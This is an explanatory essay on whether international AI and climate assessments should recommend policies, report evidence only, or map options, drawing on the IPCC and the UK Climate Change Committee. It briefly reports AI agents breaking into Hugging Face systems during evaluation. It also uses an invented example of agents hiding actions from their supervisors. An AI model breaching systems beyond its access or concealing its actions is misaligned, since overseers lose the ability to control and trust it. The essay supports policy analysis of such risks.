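# Should international AI risk assessments recommend policies or map the options?

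## What an international assessment is and how it can speak to policy

An international scientific assessment is a formal review in which experts gather the existing research on a problem that crosses borders and put it into a form governments can use. The best-known are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988. Others cover the ozone layer, biodiversity, agriculture and fresh water. Two series now cover artificial intelligence: the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in January 2025, and the reports of the UN AI Panel, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The experts who write assessments have to decide how far to go in telling governments what to do.

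Deciding how to speak to policy is hardest when an assessment finds a risk that is both serious and uncertain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) faced this problem in September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's brief on the incident. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

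A minister who reads that will ask what to do about it. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which could be read in several ways. The panel might be allowed to recommend that governments require tests before release, or only to report what tests have found so far. Or it might be allowed to compare testing with other responses, including the costs of each, and leave the choice to the minister. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 observed that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

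### What counts as an assessment

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to help people make decisions. Later writers have borrowed this definition. "Formal" means that an outsider can easily tell who took part, what they produced and on whose authority. "Public" excludes advice that a science adviser gives a minister in private.

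This definition doesn't forbid recommendations, and some of the bodies that Clark and colleagues list make them routinely. For example, scientific committees under fisheries treaties recommend catch quotas to member states. Other definitions do forbid them. The guidelines of an international assessment of agricultural science, which Kowarsch (2014) reprints in *What are scientific assessments?*, require findings to be "policy relevant, not policy prescriptive". The dispute is therefore about how assessments ought to work, which a definition can't settle.

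In Kowarsch's comparison, a typical research paper has a handful of authors, often from one discipline, who rarely answer to a political mandate and often finish within a year. A large assessment usually has more than a hundred authors, who read nearly all the relevant literature and often need four to seven years. They mostly run no new studies but add judgement, for instance about how much confidence a finding deserves when studies disagree. The agricultural guidelines ask them to flag that judgement clearly, whereas it may stay hidden in an ordinary literature review.

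Campaigning also differs from assessment because a campaigner can be accurate and still choose only the evidence that helps the cause. Assessors have to represent serious views that conflict with their own, and the agricultural guidelines include an explicit instruction not to promote their "pet topics".

Governments usually commission an assessment and experts write it. The arrangements differ mainly in who has final say over the text. At the IPCC and at IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, the short version of the report. The experts keep responsibility for the evidence. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

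The AI assessments give governments less control over the text. The International AI Safety Report came out of the United Kingdom's 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition and had full discretion over its content. An advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, and the writers decided which comments to adopt. The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN AI Panel, who serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings.

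Governments disagreed about that last arrangement. Oweke, who negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while the richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

### Credibility, relevance, legitimacy

Both camps had a point. The usual vocabulary for explaining why comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), which distinguishes three things that users look for in scientific advice.

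Credibility is whether users find the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most users cannot check this, so they rely on proxies, such as who took part and whether interests seem to have determined the result. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. Legitimacy is whether users see the process as unbiased and fair to their concerns. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy early on, when participants from developing countries began to question how few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world it included. All three qualities depend on the audience's judgement, so governments can disagree about whether the same report is credible.

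Making an assessment more relevant to policymakers can make it less credible. In November 1995 the UN's environment programme presented the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which ran to more than 1,000 pages and had over 1,500 contributing scientists, by the count of Cash and Clark (2001) in *From science to policy*. Its main intended readers, the delegates to the biodiversity treaty, largely ignored it because it addressed questions that held little interest for them. Letting the delegates set the questions would have made the assessment more relevant. But their governments had stakes in the answers, and Cash and colleagues warn that involving decision makers can reduce credibility if it looks as though politics has biased the science. Keeping them out protects credibility but risks producing an assessment that nobody uses.

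The 2003 article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information together. The working paper states more bluntly that a serious shortfall in any one of the three can make the whole effort fail, and that the researchers had found no formula for balancing them. They studied water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. A farmer in Nebraska can check what experts say about water by seeing whether the well is running low, but governments that worry about losing control of AI have no such check on their experts. The vocabulary can therefore probably be applied to AI more safely than the findings can.

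### Uptake, and why it is hard to trace

Uptake is the traceable use of an assessment in laws, treaties, targets, budgets or negotiations. A treaty text that cites the assessment counts, but a minister's change of mind counts only if somebody records it. *Effectively empowering* (Maas, Montana and colleagues, 2021) notes that people often treat uptake as the whole measure of whether an assessment works, and considers this too narrow.

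Saying that an assessment influenced policy is a stronger claim than saying that policymakers took it up. Clark and colleagues began by defining influence as governments adopting different policies from those they would have adopted otherwise, but nobody can observe what governments would have done otherwise. They then found that looking only at policies missed much of the effect. An assessment can change who takes part in a debate or what people think the problem is, and a law may follow years later, when technologies, public attention and other countries' policies have changed too. An assessment can also have an effect before its report is published, because officials and scientists learn from one another in the meetings leading up to it. Maas and colleagues point to Owens's long study of a British royal commission on pollution. Governments adopted some of the commission's recommendations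 quickly, while at the other extreme its influence was "atmospheric" and impossible to separate from everything else.

Some claims about the influence of assessments come from, or rely on, people who took part in them. In a press release on the German science news service idw, the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired one of the IPCC's three working groups, gives the IPCC's assessments much of the credit for bringing carbon pricing into the political mainstream. Kowarsch, Jabbour and colleagues (2017), again including Edenhofer, write in *A road map for global environmental assessments* that the IPCC "informed and catalysed support for" the Paris Agreement. Even Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017), who set out to describe how assessments have their effects in *Global environmental assessments*, based their account on participants' perceptions. These accounts may well be right,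 but people who have spent years on an assessment are not the best judges of what would have happened without it.

### One finding, written three ways

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A panel reviewed trials of AI agents and found that some agents hid actions from the people supervising them. Outside testers who had three months with an agent before its release caught about half of the agents that did this. Experts disagree widely about how often such hiding would lead to serious harm.

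As a recommendation, the panel could write:

> Governments should require three months of outside testing before a company releases an AI agent.

As evidence only:

> In the trials, 4 per cent of agents hid actions from their supervisors. Outside testers who had three months with each agent caught about half of these cases. Experts' estimates of the chance that such behaviour will cause serious harm within five years range from under 1 per cent to over 20 per cent.

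As an options map:

> Mandatory testing would catch about half of the agents that hide their actions, but it would delay every release by three months and burden small companies most. Mandatory incident reporting would not delay releases, but regulators would learn of a failure only after it had happened. Governments could also leave testing to the companies, though it is unknown how much testing they would do. A government that puts prevention first has reason to prefer mandatory testing, while one that expects large benefits from early release has reason to prefer incident reporting. The evidence does not settle whether prevention or early release matters more.

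All of these rest on the same trials. To reach the recommendation, the panel had to make two judgments that no trial could settle: that catching half of the bad agents is worth a three-month delay for all the harmless ones, and that governments should act before the experts agree on the harm.

The evidence-only text avoids those decisions, but a minister who reads it learns what testing does without learning how it compares with anything else. The text still involves choices about wording. The headings "Testing misses half of deceptive agents" and "Testing catches half of deceptive agents" report the same number but would give readers opposite impressions of testing. This is why Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, count as policy prescription any implicit or explicit stance on a disputed question of values where the public has reached no consensus.

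The options map needs the most research because it requires evidence on every policy it includes. This one already has a gap where the companies' own testing should be. Whoever drew it up also chose to leave out a ban and licences.

### The conditional statement

Many assessors try to be useful without recommending policies by writing conditional statements, such as "to reach X, Y is needed." The agricultural guidelines that Kowarsch reprints tell authors to use this "if…then" approach. In the invented case, an assessor might write, "To catch half of the deceptive agents before release, governments need to require outside testing."

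The statement "Y is needed to achieve X", as in "testing is needed to catch deceptive agents", is partly descriptive. Further trials could prove it wrong, and a reader who doesn't care about catching deceptive agents can still accept that it is true. But it also leans towards recommending, because somebody chose X from all the goals a government might have. If governments have already committed to X, say in a treaty, then "Y is needed" is very close to an instruction. To show that testing is needed, and not just that it would work, the panel must have examined the alternatives and found that none of them would do.

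A conditional of the form "to achieve X, do Y" also treats the goal X as fixed while the reader considers the means Y. Edenhofer and Kowarsch object to this with an example from climate policy. Suppose that limiting warming to two degrees requires a great deal of bioenergy. People who learn about the side effects of growing that much fuel may have good reason to reconsider the two-degree goal, but a sentence that starts "to stay below two degrees" leaves out that possibility.

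The "to reach X" also tends to get lost on the way to the public. In the UN AI Panel's announcement of September 2026, one of its members, Qinghua Lu, said "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones" to provide assurance for whole systems. The UN's news story appeared on Global Issues under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which leaves out the purpose and presents the need as a call.

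### Who sets the goals and who picks the means

Underneath the question of wording is an older one about how experts and politicians should divide the work. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three possible answers in 1963, in an essay on science and public opinion that Sager (2007), in *Habermas’ Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, summarises. Edenhofer and Kowarsch restate them for assessments:

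- In the technocratic model, experts set the goals and pick the means, and politicians turn the result into law.
- In the decisionist model, politicians set the goals and experts pick the means.
- In the pragmatic model, experts, politicians and the public work out both the goals and the means in discussion with one another.

These are pure types, and real arrangements mix them. The conditional statement belongs to the decisionist model, since politicians choose the goal X and scientists identify the means Y. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think this division fails because choosing the means also involves many value judgements. They propose a refined version of the pragmatic model, which they call pragmatic-enlightened.

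The fisheries committees show how a scientific recommendation can include a policy choice. If the member states have agreed on how large a fish stock they want to keep, a committee that proposes a quota is only working out the means. Without that agreement, the scientists who propose the quota are also deciding for the member states how many fish should go to this year's crews and how many should be left for later ones.

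## The case for recommending policies

Salon's *Climate scientists need power to prescribe climate policies* (2023) reports that five IPCC lead authors called in the Guardian for scientists to have the right to prescribe climate policy, and perhaps to oversee how governments carry it out. They made the call in December 2023, during the COP28 climate summit in Dubai. The five included Sonia Seneviratne, an IPCC vice-chair, and Gert-Jan Nabuurs, a coordinating lead author on three reports. Seneviratne said that as climate change gets worse, "it is becoming more difficult to be policy relevant without being prescriptive". Nabuurs objected that under the present rule "we can't make hard statements on what should be done".

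Seneviratne wanted scientists to be able to tell governments that a goal they had already set requires cutting fossil fuels and phasing them out. Nearly every government has adopted that goal, which is to hold warming well below two degrees, as agreed in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Such advice takes the conditional form "to reach X, Y is needed" and leaves the choice of goal to governments.

The five authors may not be typical. *Science for transformative change* (2024) reports interviews conducted in 2020 with 18 IPCC experts, all of whom accepted that the IPCC should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They also thought it had largely managed this, though a few expected trouble as the Paris goal came to demand more radical policies. Only 18 of the roughly 60 people approached agreed to talk, and only three of those came from the Global South, so the interviews may have missed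 some dissent.

### What silence costs

The simplest argument for recommending policies is that experts often know which measures work. Climate scientists know that warming will stop only when emissions reach net zero, which is when people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add. Engineers and economists know a lot about which technologies can get a country there. The Climate Change Committee, the UK's official climate adviser, wrote in *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025), "In many key areas, the best way forward is now clear," meaning that most cars, heating and industry should run on clean electricity.

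Governments may not have the staff to work out policies from an assessment themselves. The IPCC's latest assessment runs to more than 8,000 pages and draws on more than 66,000 articles, and the University of East Anglia's *Enhancing the impact of IPCC assessments* lists among the reports' main weaknesses that policymakers find them difficult to use. A ministry with two people working on climate can't turn 8,000 pages into a draft law, but it can use a sentence that names a measure or a number.

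Policy recommendations have to fit the country, though. A social scientist among the 18 interviewed experts said policies that work in one place fail in another, so it was hard to call even a carbon tax a good tool in a global report. Experts seem to know more about which policies work in particular places than about which work everywhere.

Another argument is that ministers will hear recommendations whether or not scientists make any. Nabuurs complained that countries are exerting growing influence as the IPCC's independent role fades. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the Dubai summit, was using the event to strike oil and gas deals, and the summit's president drew criticism for saying that a phase-out of fossil fuels would "take the world back into caves". Governments also influence the IPCC's own text. Fielder Cook (2023), in *Latest IPCC Report Downplays Risks and Hopeful Message*,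 argued that the summary they approved in March 2023 played down promising and feasible solutions.

This last complaint is a problem for the IPCC authors who want to prescribe policies. Governments that tone down a description of solutions would have even more reason to tone down a recommendation, and they would still approve the summary line by line. Allowing scientists to recommend policies would make little difference unless they also had the final say over the text.

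The remaining argument is about delay. If an assessment stops at the evidence, current policy continues until somebody else proposes a change, and the IPCC's next full report may be seven years away. The UN AI Panel makes a similar point when it warns that clear evidence on AI may come too late. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) reports that after fuel prices jumped in 2026, bills rose almost four times as much for a typical British household with a gas boiler and a petrol car as for one with a heat pump and an electric car, which gives an idea of what delay in switching can cost.

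The argument from delay shows that doing nothing is a choice that needs defending like any other. It doesn't show what to do instead, so it supports recommending a policy only if experts know the remedy. Where they don't, acting quickly could mean adopting the wrong measure.

### Recommending unasked and recommending under a mandate

Critics saw the 2023 call as a power grab. The Federalist, a conservative American magazine, covered it under the headline *U.N. Climate Scientists Want Your Government To Answer To Them* (2023). The headline is unfair to Seneviratne, who had started from goals that governments set. But the Guardian had reported that the scientists might oversee what 195 states do, and voters have not given scientists that power.

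The argument changes when a legislature has asked for the advice. A body recommends unasked when nobody with authority over the policy has requested its advice. The World Commission on Dams is close to this case because no legislature had ordered its guidelines. A body recommends under a mandate when a legislature has set a goal, ordered the body to advise on how to reach it, and kept the decision for itself. The five IPCC authors were in effect asking for a mandate, since they wanted somebody to give them the right to prescribe.

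The Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008, has had such a mandate for longer than most. British governments must set "carbon budgets", which are legal limits on the country's emissions over five years, twelve years before each period starts. The committee must advise on the level of each budget and on how far the country may use carbon credits to meet it. Under section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the minister must take this advice into account before putting a budget to Parliament. A minister who proposes a different level must publish the reasons. Both houses then vote.

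The committee also reports to Parliament every year on whether the government's policies are sufficient. Ministers can reject its recommendations, but they have to reply in public. In 2025 the UK government and the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland answered the recommendations one by one, in tables that fill about 270 pages.

### How the committee arrives at a number

The committee recommended a limit of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the seventh budget, which covers 2038 to 2042. This unit converts all greenhouse gases to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The limit averages 107 million tonnes a year, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level.

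The analysts first modelled a Britain that takes no further climate action and keeps today's mix of cars, boilers and power stations. In that scenario, emissions rise to 16 per cent above their 2023 level by 2050. The analysts then looked for ways to cut emissions in each sector of the economy.

They generally included a technology once it passed a cost test. For example, using invented numbers, if a heat pump costs £2,000 more than a gas boiler over its lifetime and avoids 20 tonnes of emissions, each tonne avoided costs £100. The government publishes a value for each tonne avoided, chosen to be consistent with reaching net zero by 2050. If that value is above £100, the heat pump passes.

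The analysts also estimated how fast each technology that passed the cost test could spread. In practice, this speed limit often mattered more than cost. They have heat pump installations in existing homes rising from 60,000 in 2023 to nearly 450,000 in 2030, a growth rate that Ireland and the Netherlands have matched, and they assume that people replace a heating system only when it reaches the end of its life. Some emissions from farming and flying would remain in 2050, and the analysts balanced these with new woodland and with machinery that removes carbon dioxide from the air. The budget is the total of the emissions left across all sectors between 2038 and 2042.

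The act also requires the advice to consider the public finances, energy policy and the effects on households, among other matters. The committee also convened a citizens' panel, but the panel took the amount of change as given and discussed only how to make it affordable and accessible.

The committee used to publish several scenarios alongside its main pathway, such as "Headwinds" and "Tailwinds". For the seventh budget it published a single pathway and analysed the uncertainties sector by sector. In January 2026, MPs asked its chair, Nigel Topping, to explain the change. According to the transcript on Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), he said that the period to 2050 is now shorter and that about 60 per cent of the emissions cuts come from electrification, where the technology is no longer very uncertain. He added that people tend to look only at the sector they care about,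 so whole-economy scenarios were not much use to them. A single pathway is a clearer recommendation, but it makes the country's other options harder for MPs to see.

### What governments did with the advice

No British government, whether Labour, coalition or Conservative, has set any of the seven carbon budgets against the committee's advice, according to *Q&A* (Evans, 2026). The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, proposed the seventh at the recommended level on 2 June 2026, telling Parliament that the government agreed with the committee's independent advice (Hansard, 2026). Parliament passed it on 24 June. The country met the first three budgets by margins of 1, 14 and 15 per cent, according to the UK government's *Carbon Budgets*.

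Governments may have accepted all seven of the committee's recommended levels because the duty to give reasons makes it politically difficult to reject the advice, or because the committee recommends levels it expects governments to accept. At the January hearing, the Labour MP Barry Gardiner pressed Topping on whether the committee had bent its advice on aviation to suit ministers, which Topping firmly denied. We can't tell from the record alone which explanation is right, because both would lead to the same result.

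Governments have followed the committee's advice less closely on how to meet the targets. On the day that Parliament passed the seventh carbon budget, the committee published a progress report saying that the government was "not moving fast enough". It found credible plans for only 44 per cent of the cuts needed to meet the UK's 2030 pledge, and no plans at all for 17 per cent. Ministers find it much easier politically to set a target for 2040 than to raise the price of gas this year.

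Part of the difference over means is deliberate, because the committee recommends a number and leaves the government to decide how to meet it. "The Government must make its own pathway," Topping said in the Climate Change Committee's *Response to the Government’s Seventh Carbon Budget target* (2026). The committee's own pathway assumes that people change their diets and that air travel grows by only 10 per cent by 2040, when it would otherwise grow by 45 per cent. Ministers rely much less on changes in behaviour and more on expensive machinery for removing carbon dioxide. According to Evans, this is one of two main reasons why the government puts the cost of the transition at about 1.2 per cent of GDP a year and the committee puts it at 0.2 per cent. The other is that the committee expects technology to get cheaper faster.

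The EU has a younger body of the same kind, the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, created by the European Climate Law. In June 2023, in *EU climate advisory board recommends ambitious 2040 climate target*, the board called for emissions 90 to 95 per cent below the 1990 level by 2040. In June 2025, as the European Commission prepared a plan that would weaken the goal, the board repeated the range and urged the EU to make the cuts domestically, without counting carbon credits bought abroad. Limb (2025), in *Top scientists rally EU to ‘stay the course’*, called the intervention unprecedented.

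Lawmakers then agreed on a 90 per cent cut but allowed credits worth up to 5 per cent of 1990 emissions. Cuts inside the EU could therefore stop at 85 per cent, below the board's range. In *2040 climate target a key milestone*, the board welcomed the deal but warned that its flexibilities could put the 2050 goal at risk. The advice seems to have shaped the headline figure, while the bargaining moved to what would count towards it.

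### Who gave experts a say over values?

The main objection to recommending policies is that expertise doesn't give anyone authority over values. Someone who knows how fast heat pumps can spread is no better qualified than anyone else to decide how many flights people should give up. A scientist who says "governments must do this" has made that decision for them, even if every fact behind it is right. Some also worry that recommending policies makes the public trust scientists less, which researchers have tested in experiments, but the objection about authority would hold even if it didn't.

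A mandated body can reply that it doesn't choose the goal. Parliament sets the target for the Climate Change Committee, and last changed it in 2019, to net zero by 2050. The committee's leaders answer to MPs, who question them in public and can change the law. When MPs asked in January 2026 how far the weakening political consensus on climate affected the advice, Topping replied: "We are not asked to give political advice. We are giving policy advice."

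This is a good reply, but it doesn't remove every value judgment, because the 2050 goal leaves some choice about how fast to move towards it. In its assessment of the seventh budget, the government compared the recommended 87 per cent cut with cuts of 83 and 89 per cent. It rejected both alternatives on practical grounds, such as the risk that a lower target would lead to too little investment. But choosing among these figures also means deciding how much today's households should pay and how much to leave to later ones.

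Fairness between countries is another value judgment that the committee could not avoid. Topping told MPs that the UK's climate pledge for 2035 is fair because it implies 2.6 tonnes of emissions per person, the world average on a path that meets the Paris goal. He acknowledged that people disagree about what is fair, depending on how much weight they give to past emissions. A country that industrialised early would owe much deeper cuts if its past emissions counted.

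A mandate therefore narrows experts' value judgments and makes a politician responsible for the result. The minister has to adopt the committee's number or explain why not, and Parliament has to vote on it. Politicians can also end the arrangement, so the goal stays under democratic control. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 by 463 votes to five, but the Conservatives and Reform UK have now both pledged to abandon the 2050 goal. If they did so, the committee would lose the basis for its recommendations.

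### Nearly 200 governments and no common legislature

An international assessment rarely has the conditions this reply depends on. The Paris Agreement comes close to supplying a goal, and some of the IPCC experts interviewed said they avoid being prescriptive by starting from it. But the agreement sets a limit for the whole world and leaves each country to decide its own share. A global panel that recommended national cuts would have to choose a definition of fairness, and so take sides between countries that emitted a great deal in the past and countries that did not. The British committee also chose one, but only for a single country, whose Parliament could overrule it.

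There is also no legislature to receive the advice. IPCC governments act by consensus, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* describes how they failed for two years to agree even on the schedule for the next reports. The same governments seem very unlikely to agree on a mandate for an assessment to recommend policies to them.

Governments can agree on narrower requests. The ozone treaty's technology panel advises governments that have already committed to phasing out particular chemicals. Climate diplomats asked the IPCC for a special report on warming of 1.5 degrees, which it delivered in 2018, and Changemakr calls it arguably the panel's most influential work. The article is by scientists campaigning to bring the IPCC closer to the negotiations, so they have an interest in that verdict. The diplomats had also asked about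 the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming and the emission paths compatible with it, not which policies to adopt. Stockholm University's *Strengthening climate action* (2025) sets out the campaigners' proposals, which include a scientific advisory body inside the UN climate convention, where it would at least be close to the governments that set the goals.

Governments share no goal for AI as definite as the two-degree limit on warming or a date for net zero. Suppose, in the invented case of agents that hide their actions, that a treaty required developers to catch half of these agents before release. An international panel could then recommend three months of outside testing with much the same authority as a fisheries committee that proposes a quota to meet an agreed target for a fish stock. Without the treaty, the panel would be deciding for nearly 200 governments how much hidden behaviour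 to tolerate and how much delay to accept to prevent it. A national AI committee on the British model would not need to wait for a treaty. It could use the international panel's evidence and the goal its own parliament had set to recommend a testing rule to a minister, who would have to accept it or explain the refusal.

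## The case for reporting evidence and stopping there

The IPCC has roughly become a panel that supplies evidence and leaves recommendations to others, but the UN first asked it for more. In *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), the resolution that endorsed the new panel, the UN General Assembly requested "a comprehensive review and recommendations" on five subjects. Two were the state of climate science and the effects of warming on societies and economies. The other three were about policy: strategies for limiting the damage, ways to strengthen existing international law, and elements for a future climate treaty.

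The IPCC split its work between three working groups. The United Kingdom chaired the group on science, the Soviet Union the group on impacts, and the United States the group on what the IPCC called the "formulation of response strategies". The third group met in Geneva in October 1989 to discuss measures such as public education and technology transfer, according to its *Policymaker Summary of Working Group III*. It also examined targets, including a cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005 and a net gain of 12 million hectares of forest a year.

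Several developing countries objected because they feared that rich countries, which supplied most of the scientists, would also dictate climate policy. The IPCC had raised money so that more delegates from developing countries could attend, but its special committee on developing countries pointed out that these countries also needed their own experts to judge the science and evaluate the proposed responses.

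On 21 December 1990 the General Assembly gave the job of negotiating the climate treaty to a separate body, the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which was open to every member state and had to take the IPCC's work into account. The committee adopted the convention less than 17 months later, and 154 states had signed it by the end of the Rio summit in June 1992, according to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The IPCC went back to assessing research. By its 1995 report, the group that had formulated response strategies was covering the "Economic and Social Dimensions of Climate Change".

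The principles that governments approved in 1998 require IPCC reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", although the reports may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies (IPCC, 2013). In a February 2010 statement, the IPCC (2010) described its goal as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information", which is its best-known formula for this division of labour.

A panel can compare policies and still keep to the formula, since the 2010 statement lists options for adapting to climate change and for limiting it among the subjects the IPCC covers. Defenders of an evidence-only assessment read the formula more strictly and would leave the comparison, as well as the choice, to governments.

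Governments have since used similar wording for other bodies, including the UN AI Panel. In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution that would provide policy-relevant evidence without prescribing policy, and governments established it in June 2025. The Assembly also wanted the panel to identify options for dealing with the problems it assesses, so its mandate, like the IPCC's, allows it to do more than report evidence.

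### How governments approve a summary

The IPCC's authority with governments depends heavily on a procedure in which their delegates agree to every sentence of the summary for policymakers. The IPCC (2013) sets out the steps:

1. Governments agree on the outline, work plan and budget of a report. They and observer organisations nominate experts, and the working group's elected officers choose the authors.
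2. The group's co-chairs take responsibility for drafting the summary while the authors write the chapters.
3. Experts review the first draft of the chapters. Governments and experts then review the second draft along with the draft summary, normally for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments.
4. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.
5. Delegates from all the governments that wish to take part meet the authors and go through the summary line by line. The authors check that each change is consistent with the chapters.
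6. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without discussing them line by line. The full IPCC then accepts the report. It can note disagreements but cannot change the approved summary.

The meeting in the fifth step usually takes about a week. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates made dozens of amendments to a 33-page draft on limiting climate change, Third World Resurgence reported. According to *Politics of approval*, governments often receive the last version only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Mach, Freeman and colleagues studied the revisions systematically and found that summaries generally get longer as governments review them.

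A government that approves a summary agrees that the summary is consistent with the underlying report. According to the IPCC (2024), a government that endorses a report acknowledges that it is a "definitive assessment" produced by the agreed procedures. The government doesn't promise to cut emissions or vote for any treaty. It commits to even less on the chapters, which are marked on the cover as accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail".

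Even so, some governments accept reports only with reservations. In Berlin, many developing countries attached conditions to their acceptance of the full report. Four years later, governments adopted the summary on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States refused to endorse its findings, according to *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018), written for the Third World Network.

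The authors' one firm protection in these sessions is that the summary may not include anything that contradicts the chapters or lacks a basis in them. This rule stops delegates from inserting false claims, but they can more easily remove true ones, because a shorter summary is still consistent with the chapters. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened the message of the 2023 summary.

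### Why stop at the evidence

Governments that want different things can still agree on facts. An oil exporter and a low-lying island state want different climate treaties, but both can approve a sentence about how much the seas have risen, because approving it doesn't commit them to any policy. Once they have approved it, neither can easily dispute it in negotiations. If the report also recommended phasing out oil, the exporter would have a reason to fight over the sea-level finding too.

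The economist Richard Tol, who has written for IPCC reports and is one of the panel's harshest critics, accepts this argument. He thinks governments should reform the panel but not abolish it. In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022), he expects that without a common knowledge base, climate talks would slide from "disagreements about what to do to disagreements about what is what".

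Scientists who haven't recommended a policy are also easier to defend when people attack it. In 2005 two British politicians, Dick Taverne and Nigel Lawson, criticised the IPCC together with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries. An IPCC contributor replied in *Climatic clarity* (Prospect, 2005) that governments had negotiated Kyoto and the scientists had never recommended it. Neutrality didn't prevent the attack, but it gave the contributor an answer that wouldn't have been available if the IPCC had endorsed Kyoto. The contributor also believed that only neutrality allows the IPCC to attract the best scientists, but offered no evidence for this.

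The third reason is that elected governments should make the choices that depend on values, and technical work can involve such choices without making them obvious. In the 1990s the Swiss government objected to an IPCC chapter on models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. It officially complained about procedure, but according to Tol, Swiss officials said in private that using such models meant telling governments what their carbon tax should be.

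A made-up example shows why this might worry them. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will cause £1,000 of damage in a hundred years. Economists convert future damage into today's money by discounting it, or reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1 per cent a year the damage is worth about £370 today, and at 4 per cent about £20, so a tax equal to the damage would be more than 18 times higher at the lower rate. The choice of rate depends partly on forecasts of economic growth and partly on how much people today should care about those not yet born.

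The same round of reports produced a worse dispute, over the value of human life. Economists had valued risks to life by what people were willing to pay to reduce them, so the lives of richer people appeared to be worth more. India and other poorer countries took offence, and the summary for policymakers disowned the chapter. Tol presents this as politics overriding scholarship, but the objectors had a point, since valuing lives by people's ability to pay is an ethical choice even if many published papers make it.

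### Evidence that governments would rather not see

Tol's main criticism is that the IPCC avoids judging whether past policies worked. When its first report came out in 1990, there were hardly any climate policies to evaluate. Finland and Poland introduced the first carbon taxes that year. By the time of the sixth report, published in 2021 and 2022, economists had evaluated many real policies, and Tol argues that the report largely ignored this work when estimating what cutting emissions costs.

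Some of the findings Tol cites are awkward for the governments concerned. One study found that 70 per cent of households that bought a subsidised electric car would have bought one anyway. Another found that a carbon tax had reduced emissions in Finland but not in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway or Sweden. Other studies found that carbon prices cut emissions, though Tol doubts that they ruled out other explanations.

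He also compared the effect of carbon prices in 24 of the models in the IPCC's database with five studies of real carbon prices. Three of the studies found that each dollar of tax per tonne cuts emissions by about 0.12 per cent, so a 50-dollar tax would cut them by roughly 6 per cent. Of the 24 models, 21 predicted larger cuts. The other two studies also found larger cuts, and five studies are few, so the comparison is a reason to check the models against experience but does not prove them wrong.

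Tol's explanation is that officials tolerate criticism of their plans, which they can still change, but dislike announcing that a policy they championed has failed. In his example, the draft summary of the 2014 report explained that countries struggle to agree on binding emission targets because each benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own. Governments removed the passage. That December, at the climate talks in Lima, they gave up on negotiating binding targets and asked each country to propose its own contribution.

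The passage was removed even though it reported only evidence and recommended nothing. This is a serious problem for defenders of the IPCC's procedure, but less so for defenders of evidence-only assessment. "Seventy per cent of buyers would have bought the car anyway" is a finding, and a panel can publish it without telling anyone to end the subsidy. The IPCC has published some findings of this kind. Tol notes that one chapter of its sixth report concluded that most of the specific policies studied, such as the EU's emissions trading system, had reduced emissions.

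Tol would take control of the IPCC away from foreign and environment ministries and give it to research ministries, funding agencies or national academies of science. These bodies would care more about academic quality, but they don't negotiate treaties, so the people who do would no longer have agreed to the facts. Tol replies that the IPCC needed political support in its early years and has since won it, but the American refusal in 2018 is a reason to doubt that the support is secure. Unlike the IPCC, the two AI assessments don't let governments delete findings, but they also don't have any government's formal agreement to those findings.

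### Frustration inside the IPCC

Another objection comes from people who have spent years writing the reports. For *A Model at its Limits*, Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC contributors between October 2024 and January 2025, and they described the IPCC as having an "identity crisis". Three other scholars declared in 2022 that the bargain between climate science and society was broken, because so many reports had led to so little action.

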